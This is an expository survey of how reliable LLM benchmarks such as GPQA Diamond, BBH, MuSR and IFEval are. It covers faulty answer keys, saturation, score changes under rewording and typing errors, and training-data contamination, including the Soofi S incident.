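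Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, looked for faults in samples from 15 older tests that many people considered saturated. They gave the questions to several leading models and checked by hand any question that a model got wrong. In a sample of 300 arithmetic problems from the SVAMP test, they found 27 badly written questions and three more with a wrong answer key. One problem mentions 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are, but the answer in the key is 2. On SVAMP and three other tests, including GSM8K, the faulty questions outnumbered the errors reported for leading models.

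Faulty questions do not explain all the errors that models still make on these tests. When Vendrow and colleagues removed the faulty questions, most of the cleaned tests still had no model with a perfect score. One remaining question describes someone who stirs coffee with a pen, after which "it" gets full of ink, and several models wrongly answered that "it" was the pen. Such mistakes had gone unnoticed because people assumed that the last few per cent of errors were noise from faulty questions.

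Three of the 15 samples came from tasks that are also in BBH: counting objects, logical deduction and following directions. Of the 600 questions in these three samples, nine (1.5%) were faulty, all in the same task. That is a much lower rate than SVAMP's, but the method can't find a faulty question if every model gives the key's answer. The samples also leave out 20 of BBH's tasks, including those on sarcasm and causes, where the right answer is more debatable.

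MuSR does not seem to have had a comparable audit. A program sets each answer before GPT-4 writes the story, so a simple error in the answer key is unlikely, but the story can still omit a fact needed to reach that answer. When Sprague's annotators tried 34 murder mysteries, the majority disagreed with the key on two of them, either because the annotators made mistakes or because the stories may have been flawed.

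#### Suspect questions in GPQA

Experts in biology, physics and chemistry are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to send them only the questions most likely to contain errors. Strong models should do better than weak ones on a sound question. If they do worse, the answer key may be wrong.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turned this idea into a statistical test. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, gives each model an ability θ and describes each question by a curve:

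probability of matching the key = c + (d − c) × σ( a(θ − b) )

Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, b is the question's difficulty, and a sets how steeply the curve changes around that difficulty. The probability starts near c for very weak models, which can only guess, and approaches d for very strong ones. On a sound question, d should be close to 1.

Land and Bikel first estimated the ability of 114 models, using questions on which better models generally did better. They then fitted each question's curve twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once at 0. With d at 0, the curve falls as ability rises, so the strongest models almost never match the key. If the falling curve fits the answers better, the method flags the question. It flagged six of the 165 GPQA Diamond questions they analysed.

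Across the seven benchmarks combined, 95% of the 200 most suspicious items turned out to have a wrong key. That figure isn't strong support for the six flags, because nobody in the study checked whether those six were errors. The team had GPT-5.4 judge which keys were wrong, but they didn't trust that procedure on GPQA, whose questions are hard to settle without expertise. When they calculated their method's accuracy, they assumed that all of GPQA's keys were correct.

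Better models may get a question wrong more often because it has a tempting wrong option, not because its answer key is wrong. In the invented bromine question from the section on the four tests, a model that knows no chemistry picks the correct option, C, about a quarter of the time by luck. A better model that knows both reactions but loses track of the geometry picks A every time, so it does worse even though the key is right. Land and Bikel acknowledge that the answers alone cannot distinguish this case from a faulty key, and they treat the flagged items as a list for review. The risk of flagging a question with a correct key is probably higher on GPQA than on most tests, because its writers set out to make questions that knowledgeable people from other fields would get wrong.

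Other audits also suggest that flags need checking. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* uses a related method, which flags questions whose results don't rise and fall with the rest of the test. Reviewers confirmed serious faults in up to 84% of the flagged questions, so even in the best case about one in six was sound. For *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited the answer key of a medical test. On 94 questions, all 12 models were wrong and at least eight chose the same wrong option. Claude faulted only 59 of these questions, though as a language model it may share the others' mistakes.

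The flags can also miss errors. A wrong answer key looks correct if the best models make the same mistake as the question writer or have learned the key from the web.

Experts have revised the Diamond set at least once. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of worked solutions with deliberate errors, kept 191 of the 198 questions and noted that one of GPQA's original validators had doubted the answers to several questions. The seven omitted questions are 3.5% of the set, close to the 3.6% that Land and Bikel flagged. This may be coincidence, since questions can be dropped for reasons other than a wrong answer key, but both figures suggest that a handful of questions are faulty rather than dozens.

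Researchers at NYU had been more pessimistic in 2024. They proposed the 74% agreement among GPQA's experts as an estimate of the highest meaningful score, because the remaining questions probably contained mistakes. That is a reasonable estimate for the full dataset, but not for Diamond, which GPQA's creators filtered for agreement. If a quarter of the answers in Diamond's key were wrong, models could hardly score 96% unless they had memorised the key or shared its errors.

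### Where the tests stand in late 2026

GPQA Diamond is the only one of the four tests with many recent results. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-6 Astra first, with 96.3% at extra-high effort and 96.1% at maximum effort. Gemini 3.8 Flash followed with 95.3% at high effort. Astra's two scores differ by less than one question, and more reasoning apparently no longer helps it on this test.

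Developers of leading models have mostly stopped publishing scores for the other three, so the latest available figures vary in age:

| Test | Score (%) | Model | Date | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 96.3 | GPT-6 Astra | October 2026 | extra-high effort |
| IFEval | 92.6 | Qwen3.5-397B | undated listing | type of score not given |
| BBH | over 90 | leading models | February 2025 | not given |
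| MuSR | about 82 | GPT-4 | 2023 | explanation and solved example |

GPQA Diamond is saturated in the strict sense used by Akhtar and colleagues. BBH very probably is too, since Kazemi and colleagues reported near-perfect scores on many of its tasks almost two years ago. IFEval looks close to saturated. If 92.6% is a prompt-level score, it leaves about 40 failed prompts. It is unclear whether MuSR is saturated. GPT-4's 82% is its average across the three types of puzzle, weighted by the number of items. If a model from 2023 could do that well with help, current models can probably do much better, but this would need to be tested.

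When models score close to 100%, faulty questions can change their ranking. Suppose that seven of the 198 Diamond questions have wrong answer keys, which is roughly what Land and Bikel's rate implies if all their flags are right. A model that answers every question correctly will match 191 keys and score 96.5%. A weaker model might miss two of the sound questions but give the same wrong answer as the key on three of the faulty ones, in which case it will score 97.0% and rank first. GPT-6 Astra misses about seven questions, so on this assumption its score may already be as high as a model can get without giving wrong answers.

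Faulty answer keys do much less damage at lower scores. In *From Small to Large*, removing 125 flagged questions raised the accuracy of all 12 models by two to three points but left their order almost unchanged. The only change was that one of two DeepSeek models tied at 86.83% moved 0.3 points ahead of the other. A wrong key lowers most models' scores by about the same amount, so it affects the scores more than the ranking, except where models are nearly equal.

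Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, explain saturation with a simple model. A question separates systems best when its difficulty is close to their ability, and it can't separate them at all if they all get it right or all get it wrong. As systems improve, the useful part of a fixed test therefore shrinks to its hardest questions. If the leading systems all answer the same 180 of the 198 Diamond questions correctly, only the other 18 can separate them, and the faulty questions are likely to be among those 18.

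Esposito and Zhang conclude that the field needs more questions from top experts, and that companies will pay for too few because most of the benefit goes to others. Their evidence on the cost of such experts comes from micro1, which supplies expert labour and would gain if the advice were followed, but the argument about difficulty doesn't depend on that evidence.

Testers have responded by revising and replacing their tests. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions from its own knowledge test and revised ambiguous or erroneous ones. Good hard questions are scarce, which limits the size of harder replacements. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes a physics test with 40 problems and a test of computer work with 66 tasks. At a score of 50%, their standard errors are about eight and six percentage points. Models have plenty of room to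 improve on such tests, but each test on its own is even less exact than GPQA Diamond.

### BIG-Bench Extra Hard

For BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), the successor to BBH, Kazemi's team replaced each of the 23 tasks with a harder one that requires similar reasoning. For example, the model now follows seven dancers who keep changing partners, with instructions such as repeating "Action 1" from earlier in the song, instead of following balls through three swaps. The sorting task now uses an alphabet with two letters swapped. BBEH has 4,520 questions, with 200 per task except for one task that has 120.

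To make the tasks hard enough, the team tested them on two Gemini models and revised them until both scored below 70% on each task. Making the questions longer did not always work. BBH has a task about expressions such as "(not True) or False", and one of the Gemini models solved even very long ones by writing a line of Python that evaluated the whole expression. The new version mixes in statements in words and mathematical claims that the model must first judge true or false.

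This procedure may have made the test slightly unfair to Google's own models, because the team rejected versions that Gemini scored well on but not versions that only a competitor's model would have scored well on.

BBEH also averages its task scores in an unusual way. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) describes the official score as an adjusted harmonic mean. For two scores x and y, the unadjusted harmonic mean is 2/(1/x + 1/y). A model with 90% on one task and 10% on the other has an ordinary average of 50% but a harmonic mean of 18%. A zero on any task would make the unadjusted score zero, which is presumably why the official version is adjusted.

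A model's overall score depends heavily on which average is used. By harmonic mean, the best general-purpose model in the original paper scored 9.8% and the best model specialized in reasoning scored 44.8%. The paper also gives 23.9% and 54.2%, apparently as ordinary averages. The harmonic mean prevents high scores on some tasks from masking a serious weakness on others, but it also makes the total depend heavily on the worst few tasks, each with only 200 questions.

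Scores have risen fast. These are the results that Google published in 2026 for its small open Gemma models:

| Model | GPQA Diamond (%) | BBEH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 84.3 | 74.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 82.3 | 64.8 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 78.8 | 53.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 58.6 | 33.1 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 43.4 | 21.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 42.4 | 19.3 |

The three largest Gemma 4 models are within six points of one another on GPQA Diamond but 21 points apart on BBEH, so the newer test separates them much better. It may not separate the strongest models, because a 31-billion-parameter model already scores 74.4% and much larger ones may be near the top. Few developers report BBEH scores. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, listed only nine models on BBEH in May 2026, with Gemma 4 31B in first place.

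For weak models, BBEH has the opposite problem. *ReSyn* tested models with about seven billion parameters, and one did worse than a program that always gives the most common answer for each task. The paper's training method raised the score to 14.29%, about 27% higher than the starting model's, but the trained model still beat random guessing on only 11 of the 23 tasks.

### Uses for a saturated test

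A test may still rank weaker models when it can't rank the best ones. Vals AI's scores on GPQA Diamond run from 27% to 95%. In Google's table, Gemma 4 31B leads E4B by almost 26 points, or about six standard errors. People choosing a model for a phone or laptop are more likely to compare models of this size than GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Rankings over such a wide range are also stable. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* ranks 66 models on GPQA, IFEval and two other tests, before and after removing questions that resemble one another. With 64% to 82% of the questions removed, the new rankings still correlated with the old ones at 0.97 to 0.98. GPQA's ranking was the least stable of the four when more questions were removed. The high correlation comes mostly from the large differences between strong and weak models, so it doesn't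 show that the order of the top five is meaningful.

Developers can also use an old test to notice when a change has made a model worse, even if the best models already score close to 100%. If a company compresses a model to make it cheaper to run, and its GPQA Diamond score falls from 95% to 85%, the model is getting about 20 more questions wrong and the company should find out why. Vendrow and colleagues would keep using cleaned-up versions of easy tests until models make no mistakes at all, because a company that relies on a model for simple work needs to know about its remaining failures, even if they affect only 2% of questions.

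A low score on an old test may point to a fault in the testing. Vals AI lists Mistral Medium 3.5 at 34.85% on GPQA Diamond, below the older and smaller Mistral Small 3.1 at 44.19%. Upstage lists Medium 3.5 at 77.5%, at high effort. That gap of more than 40 points is far too large to come from chance or a few wrong answers in the key. The most likely causes are the effort setting or answers that the marking program couldn't read, and anyone with access to the model's replies could check that in a few minutes.

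## How much do scores change when questions are reworded?

All four tests word each item in only one way. A person who can work out when the 09:40 train arrives can still do so if the question calls it "the twenty to ten", and a score would mean more if models could do the same. To check whether they can, researchers give models several versions of each item. Some versions change the wording but keep the meaning and the correct answer. Others add typing errors, change the layout or alter the task itself. A lower score on an altered task may only mean that the new task is harder.

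The size of the effect also depends on what researchers count. Suppose a test has 100 items in ten wordings each, and a model gets 80 items right in every wording and misses one wording of each of the other 20. It answers 98% of the 1,000 prompts correctly, but only 80% of the items correctly in every wording. A headline that rewording "cuts the score to 80%" would mislead readers into thinking the model fails far more of the reworded prompts than it does.

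### Layout and instructions

The best-known early result comes from Melanie Sclar and colleagues, who in 2023 changed only layout details in the prompts, such as capitals, spaces and separators. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores moved by as much as 76 percentage points, though a change that large was not typical.

Some of this sensitivity comes from the marking. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, left the questions alone and rewrote the instructions and answer format around them in 12 ways. They tested seven models on six benchmarks. When they compared the probabilities of the options, as the Open LLM Leaderboard did, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2-9B on ARC Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the format. They then had Gemma write its answers, and another language model judged whether each one matched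 the key. The standard deviation across the 12 formats fell from 28 points to half a point. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the second method. That is impossible with 12 formats and so small a standard deviation, so it is presumably a misprint for 1.7.)

Hua's team conclude that models are steadier than people thought and that rigid marking exaggerates how much their scores change. On MATH, where a program can recognise that two expressions are equal, the program gave rankings as stable as the judge's. The evidence from GPQA Diamond is weaker. The team ranked four open models under each format and measured how well the rankings agreed, with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.15 with option probabilities and only 0.50 with the judge. That rose to 0.90 when they added three commercial models, but those were probably so far ahead of the open ones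 on such hard questions that they would stay ahead under almost any format.

Human annotators also marked Gemma's answers to 50 GPQA questions under all 12 formats. On 24 of the 50, Gemma was right under some formats and wrong under others. It was probably guessing on many of these, so a change of format could easily change its answer.

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) reworded the instruction for each task in BBH and in LMENTRY, a set of elementary language tasks, rather than the individual items. On the vast majority of tasks, the top three models with the original instruction were not the top three on average over all the wordings. On LMENTRY, models built on Meta's early LLaMA could compete with Google's older T5 family when each model got its best wording. They tended to lag behind on average because they did extremely badly with many of the wordings. Which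 family is better therefore depends on whether the user has time to search for a good prompt. These models are long out of date, so their rankings no longer matter.

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, ran seven small open models on reworded versions of four BBH tasks, including snarks and causal judgement. They also explain why having one wording per item is a statistical problem. In simplified form, they write a model's result on an item as

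result = ability on the item + effect of the wording + chance error

The same few people usually write a whole test in a similar style, so the effects of their wording may all push the score in the same direction. These effects would average out over many items if the wordings were a random sample of all the ways people might ask. Adding more items in the same style would not reduce any such bias, and the standard error does not include it. Using several wordings per item does help, although nobody knows the full range of ways people would ask.

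### Average scores after rewording

In the largest study of reworded questions, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks. They left the answer options unchanged and tested 34 models. They excluded GPQA because its questions seemed too technical to paraphrase.

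On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored higher with the original wording than with typical mixtures of wordings, five scored about the same and one scored lower. Because MMLU has thousands of questions, even a tiny difference can put a model among the 28, so this count shows the direction of the effect but not its size. The models averaged about 59% on the original questions and 54% on the paraphrases, though the two averages may not cover the same questions.

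The rankings hardly changed. Lunardi's team measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of models in the same order and −1 if they disagree on every pair. It was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks, so fewer than one pair in 20 changed order. As with the shortened tests, much of this agreement comes from the large gaps between models, whose average scores ranged from 24% to 87%.

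Nobody had checked those paraphrases by hand, so some of the drop could come from paraphrases that changed the question. Faghih's team generated paraphrases with GPT-4.1-mini, used two automatic filters to remove those that seemed to change the meaning, and had human annotators check about 1,250 of the remaining pairs. The annotators confirmed that 92% to 98% of the pairs they checked, depending on the dataset, asked the same thing.

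The team tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. On GSM8K, every model's average score across all wordings was 3.3 to 6.4 points lower than its score on the original wording. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 94.0% to 89.7%. On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, five of the 13 models improved.

Some of the drop on GSM8K may come from the few paraphrases that changed the problem. If about 5% of the paraphrases no longer had the original answer, correct responses to them would be marked wrong and every model's score would fall by a similar amount, which is roughly what happened. Faghih and colleagues report that a stricter check left their conclusions unchanged. When they took each model's most common answer across the wordings, GPT-4.1 scored 93.6% again, so it could usually solve the problems and failed only on some wordings.

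An average score can also stay the same while many individual results change, if a model gains as many correct answers as it loses. Faghih and colleagues report that on up to 23% of questions, the result for the original wording differed from the most common result across wordings. Not all of these differences are between right and wrong, because on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, a model can also decline to answer. GPT-3.5 got 9.1% of questions right in the original wording and 6.8% when scored by its most common result across wordings, but the two results differed on 21.8% of questions. At most 15.9% (9.1 + 6.8) can have changed between right and not right, so on at least 5.9% GPT-3.5 switched between a wrong answer and no answer.

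Small models also gain some correct answers and lose others when easier questions are reworded. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found that two models with about seven billion parameters scored six to ten points lower on reworded science questions, even though they correctly answered some that they had got wrong in the original wording.

In most of these studies a language model wrote the paraphrases, and its tidy prose may be easier to understand than what people really type. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (Truong, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) sought more variety by having a language model rewrite questions as each of 1,200 imaginary people might, given details such as their age, education, first language and hobbies. It compared the results with those for a rewrite in standard American English, to separate the effect of style from the effect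 of rewriting. Most of the personal styles lowered the scores of the ten models tested. Some styles gave low scores with every model, so a benchmark in standard English may overstate how well a model serves certain users. But the styles are a model's impressions of how such people write, and real people might write quite differently.

### IFEval++

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, extended IFEval to ten versions of each of its 541 prompts. The result, IFEval++, contains the original and nine variants of three kinds. One original prompt asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about how to get a good night's sleep. Its variants include:

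- **Rephrasing:** the model must write "a blog-style article" on the same subject, still with at least 400 words.
- **Extra request:** the prompt also asks for plain text with a blank line between paragraphs. The program does not check this.
- **Altered constraint or task:** the post must now have around 450 words.

Only the first kind is true rewording. The extra request is meant to be harmless, but it gives the model one more thing to do. "Around 450 words" is harder than "at least 400" because a reply can also be too long.

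To summarize the results, the team use a measure called reliable@k:

reliable@k = items on which the model passes all k versions / all items

With k = 1 this is ordinary accuracy on the original prompts. The team tested 46 models, with strict marking at prompt level. These are the results for four of them, in percent:

| Model | Original only | With 3 rephrasings | With 3 extra requests | With 3 alterations | All ten versions |
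|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 92.1 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 71.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6 | 48.4 | 41.0 | 37.8 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 41.4 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 22.2 |

The last column has attracted the most attention. According to the paper's summary, performance can drop by up to 61.8%. That is the relative drop for Qwen3-0.6B, whose score fell from 58.0 to 22.2, or about 36 percentage points.

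Reliable@k can only stay the same or fall as researchers add versions, even if the new versions are no harder than the original. If GPT-5 had passed each version with a probability of 95.9%, independently of the others, it would have passed all ten on only 66% of the items. It passed all ten on 78.4% because its failures were concentrated on certain items. It could have had the same score while passing nearly 98% of all 5,410 prompts, if it had failed only one version of each remaining item.

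In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) scored Llama-2-70B-chat on different wordings of the same requests. Its average score was 29.2 with one wording, 9.4 when they counted only the worst result among 11 wordings, and 54.9 when they counted only the best.

The three middle columns of the IFEval++ table are easier to compare, because each covers four versions. Rephrasing lowered all four models' scores less than the extra requests or the alterations did. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rephrasings on 90.4% of the items, so on about 30 of the 541 items it passed the original wording but failed at least one rephrasing. With one rephrasing, it passed both versions on 93.3%. So for a strong model, most of the fall to 78.4% came from versions that changed the task. Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model, lost almost 17 points from rephrasing alone.

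The order of the models also changed. Google's Gemma-3-27B ranked 17th of 26 open models on the original prompts and seventh on all ten versions. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that reliability is a separate quality from accuracy. That may be true, but the scores were close together. On the original prompts, Gemma was only 3.3 points, or about 18 items, behind seventh place. On all ten versions, the models from second to eighth place were within 2.2 points of one another, so a dozen items could have moved Gemma up or down several places.

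Before building IFEval++, the team ran a pilot with Qwen3-8B. They took 48 prompts with a word limit and changed only the limit, from 50 to 800 words in steps of ten, with "at least", "at most" or "around" before the number. Going from "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many replies fail. This changes the task but doesn't make it harder, since every reply that meets the first limit also meets the second. The replies probably fail because the model writes a new one for each prompt. Changing one digit can change an early word, and every later word depends on it, so the new reply may exceed even the looser limit.

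Another experiment suggests that many failures are due to chance rather than misunderstanding. When the small Qwen3-4B had three attempts at each version and needed only one to pass, it did better on all ten versions than Llama-3.3-70B did with one attempt. A company can use this method only if it has a program that can pick out the good reply, such as one that counts words.

The team used one language model to write the variants and another, GPT-5-mini, to find faulty ones. In a trial with 3,000 deliberately flawed prompts, GPT-5-mini missed only three. It also found mistakes in the original IFEval, which the team corrected before running the models. They argue that most of the items are valid because GPT-5 passed 78.4% of them, and no model could pass an impossible one. This doesn't show whether the other 21.6% are valid, since a single faulty variant is enough to fail an item.

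### The Wording Effect

In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) took 500 problems each from GSM8K, MMLU and MATH-Hard (a set of difficult mathematics problems) and generated an average of 20 variants per problem. Some variants only changed the wording or made the question more polite. Others turned the problem into a story, pseudo-code or a question from a chef or a farmer. One language model wrote the variants, a second discarded those whose answer had changed, and a third marked the replies of eight open models.

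The answers changed in both directions. For each model, the team report the share of problems that it got right in every version, in the original version, and in at least one version. These are the results for four models on GSM8K, in percent:

| Model | Right in every version | Right in the original | Right in at least one version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 38.0 | 94.8 | 99.0 |
| Phi-4 | 38.2 | 93.4 | 99.2 |
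| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.8 | 82.6 | 97.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.8 | 48.4 | 91.2 |

The large number of versions explains much of Phi-4's wide range, from 38.2 to 99.2. A model that had a 95% chance of solving each of 20 versions, independently of the others, would get all 20 right on only 36% of the problems. Across all models and tests, 67% of problems changed from right to wrong or the reverse in at least one variant. Only 30% of these changes appeared in a single variant chosen at random, so one rewording would have changed the mark on about a fifth of the problems.

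The rates for each type of change are more informative, because they do not grow with the number of versions. Of the questions they had originally answered correctly, models got 11.7% wrong when whitespace was added, 27.9% when the problem was told as a story, 41.2% when it was turned into pseudo-code, and 48.9% when it was split into a series of smaller questions. Pseudo-code also corrected 21.6% of the wrong answers, more than any other change with a reported figure. The most harmful changes were largely the same across the eight models.

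Extra spaces cannot change the meaning of a problem, so the 11.7% loss from adding them suggests how many answers a model may lose after almost any change to the prompt. The loss from storytelling was 16 points higher, and that difference probably has more to do with the story itself. Even among the answers to which a model had given the highest probabilities, it lost 18.5%.

No human checked the variants or the marking. Thakur and colleagues acknowledge this and call it the most important open question about their exact numbers. In one of their examples, the original problem gives the thickness of a few books and asks for the total. The paper prints only part of the version that splits this problem into smaller questions. That part asks how thick the third book is and how much thinner it is than the second, but it contains no measurements. Phi-4 replied that there was not enough information,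 and the judge marked this wrong. Phi-4's answer was correct if the full version also left out the measurements.

Another odd result is Qwen3-8B's 48.0% on the original GSM8K problems, where Faghih's team measured 93.2%. The 45-point gap suggests an error in one of the studies, probably the one with the low score, where a length limit may have cut off the model's reasoning. In one of Thakur's examples, Qwen3-8B also fails to add up the price of four apples at $3 and two oranges at $5 when the question mentions a farmers' market. That detail is unlikely to be the cause if the model can solve harder problems of this kind.

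Thakur's team repeated the experiment with other models as writer, checker and judge. The order of the models from most to least fragile stayed almost the same, but the share of problems on which a model went from a correct answer to a wrong one fell from 45.9% to as low as 34.0%. So up to about a quarter of the reported losses depended on which models filled those three roles.

The paper also concludes that the best models depend most on the wording, because they lose more answers than they gain. This imbalance is largely a result of their high starting scores. A model that gets 95% of the original problems right can lose up to 95 percentage points but gain only 5, while a model that gets 10% right can lose only 10 but gain up to 90. The "every version" column gives a fairer comparison, and the two strongest models score highest there.

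### Typing errors and altered options

People make mistakes when they type, so researchers also test models on text that contains errors. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) applied typing errors, odd spacing, stray characters, added context and paraphrases to GPQA and five other multiple-choice tests. Models had to reply with a letter. The team had people check samples of the changes most likely to destroy the meaning, such as merged words, and found that nearly all of the sampled questions could still be answered.

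The next table shows how many percentage points models lost on the most damaging change in each group, averaged over the six tests. A typical change in the group would lower scores by less.

| Model | Typing and spacing errors | Stray characters before and after the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
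| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typing and spacing errors lowered every model's scores, including those of the strongest. Paraphrases lowered scores only slightly, except for GPT-5. The team ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it might have done better at its usual settings. But chain of thought did not help Claude Opus 4.5 much, reducing its average loss under the worst typing and spacing errors only from 2.8 points to 2.4.

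A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. This figure includes swaps between two neighbours that leave the other four models in place, which lower the rank correlation only from 1 to 0.94. The average correlations were between 0.87 and 0.91 for split words and for extra spaces around punctuation, so those changes moved few models far. For quotation marks and line breaks around the prompt, they were about 0.65, which means the order changed substantially. Lunardi's team found that rankings hold, but they used a different measure, changed only the wording of the questions, and compared models that were further apart.

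Romanou and colleagues also calculate a brittleness score, the share of the variation in a model's marks that comes from different versions of the same question. Suppose a model answers four versions of each of two questions. If it gets all four versions of one question right and all four of the other wrong, its accuracy is 50% and its brittleness is 0. If it gets two versions of each right, its accuracy is still 50%, but its brittleness is 1, because all the variation is between versions of the same question.

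On GPQA and MMLU, more than half of the variation came from differences between versions of the same question. The team attributes this to many models now knowing about the same amount of this material, which leaves sensitivity to form as the main remaining difference. For GPQA, guessing seems at least as likely an explanation. A model that picks a letter at random for each version would have a brittleness close to 1, whatever the wording, and the smaller models in the study probably had to guess on many GPQA questions when they could not reason first.

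Kodavali and Singh (2026), in *LANTERN*, ran similar tests on GPQA, MuSR and IFEval, using open models with up to 14 billion parameters. For the multiple-choice benchmarks, they mistyped, doubled or removed letters in 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in each question.

GPQA scores showed no clear trend. The researchers suggest that the questions are so difficult that typing errors hardly matter. This could be because small models barely beat guessing on GPQA even without typing errors, so they had few correct answers to lose. If so, the lack of a trend is poor evidence that GPQA scores withstand typing errors. On MuSR, mistyped letters lowered Phi-4's score by up to 9.79 points (74 of the 756 items), and doubled or missing letters lowered it by about seven points. A few smaller models improved slightly.

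Kodavali and Singh also altered the answer options, which changes the item itself. In one version, they replaced the correct option with "None of these", which made that the right answer to every question. Scores fell sharply on GPQA but rose on MuSR. When there were only two or three options, the models tended to choose "None of these" whatever the other options were, so the rise on MuSR does not mean that they had become better at solving its problems.

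On IFEval, the average loss was 2.85%, but here too the task changed. One original prompt asks for exactly two different names that people use for God. Llama-3.1-8B gave Jehovah and Allah and passed. When the prompt asked for exactly four, the model gave Jehovah, Allah and Yahweh, then repeated Yahweh more than a dozen times.

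## Have models seen the test questions?

All four tests are public, so a developer can train a model on their items without meaning to. This does not always raise the score, because the effect depends on how often an item appears during training and at what stage.

### How test items reach a model

The simplest way for test questions to enter a model's training data is for its developer to crawl a web page that contains them. Many pages besides the official source may do so, because people quote questions in papers, discuss them in forums and re-upload whole tests. Deleting exact copies still leaves a lot of related material. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, list solution fragments, discussions and rewritten versions among the material that can still lead a model to the answer.

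Test questions also get into the question-and-answer collections that developers use in the later stages of training. The developers of Olmo 3, an open model, published the data for its reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model tries problems and earns a reward for right answers. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found that this data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported scores. The team has since fixed the error.

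Paraphrases and translations are a third way for test questions to get into training data. Developers often have a language model rewrite their training text to get more of it. If the original text contains a test question, a model can learn much the same thing from the rewritten version.

A model with web search can also find an item and its answer during the test itself, even if its training data contained neither.

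### Gates, markers and filters

GPQA has two protections against copying. Users must request access on Hugging Face, and the files contain a canary string, which is a unique string of characters. Developers can search their training data for this string and delete any document that contains it.

Both protections depend on the good behaviour of everyone who handles the questions. In the Scale AI study *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues found copies of gated tests that other users had uploaded to Hugging Face without a gate. Some of these users had removed the marker from their copies of GPQA. A developer who searches for the marker will miss these copies, and an intact marker helps only if the developer searches for it.

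Developers also filter out data that shares a sequence of words with a test. The filter for OpenAI's GPT-3 looked for runs of 13 words. It would catch an exact copy of the 15-word question about the 09:40 train but miss a paraphrase such as "Anna catches the twenty to ten and travels for an hour and 25 minutes. What time does she get in?" Searching for shorter runs catches more copies but also removes unrelated text. A filter for runs of four words would remove every page with the phrase "when does it arrive".

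Spiesberger's team tried several developers' filters on pairs of test items and training passages that posed the same problem in different words. For CodeForces, a set of programming contest problems, the best filter removed 6.5% of the pairs, and all the filters together removed 10.9%. For MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, together they removed 0.6%. These figures probably make the filters look worse than they are, because the pairs came from data that the Olmo team had already filtered, presumably removing the copies that were easiest to catch.

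### Soofi S

In July 2026 a consortium of German research institutes and companies released Soofi S, an open model for German and English. It beat Nemotron 3 Nano, an Nvidia model with the same architecture, by 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond, according to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026).

Part of the training data was a collection called QA-base, which the consortium had made by paraphrasing the practice questions of 25 benchmarks in English and German. Practice questions are fair to use, but the program that gathered them selected them only by their label. Datasets on Hugging Face are usually divided into splits, with names such as "train" for practice material and "test" for the real test. GPQA has no practice material, and all its questions are in one split with the site's default label, "train". The program therefore collected the test itself,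 including the Diamond questions.

*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) reports that QA-base made up about 0.05% of the data for the second phase of training, and that GPQA was only part of QA-base. Over that phase, the model's score on GPQA Diamond rose from 32.3% to 43.4%, or from 64 to 86 of the 198 questions. The score rose gradually, with no jump when the contaminated data came in, and the developers noticed nothing unusual.

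Soon after the release, people outside the project found the paraphrased GPQA questions in the published QA-base. The consortium confirmed the finding and described the incident in a new version of its report, which The Decoder covered on 24 July. An audit found three more benchmarks with the same labelling problem (TruthfulQA, BLiMP and Inverse Scaling), but the consortium had published no scores on them. It withdrew its GPQA scores and released a corrected QA-base. It also recalculated the averages of all 16 models in its comparison without GPQA, which did not change their order.

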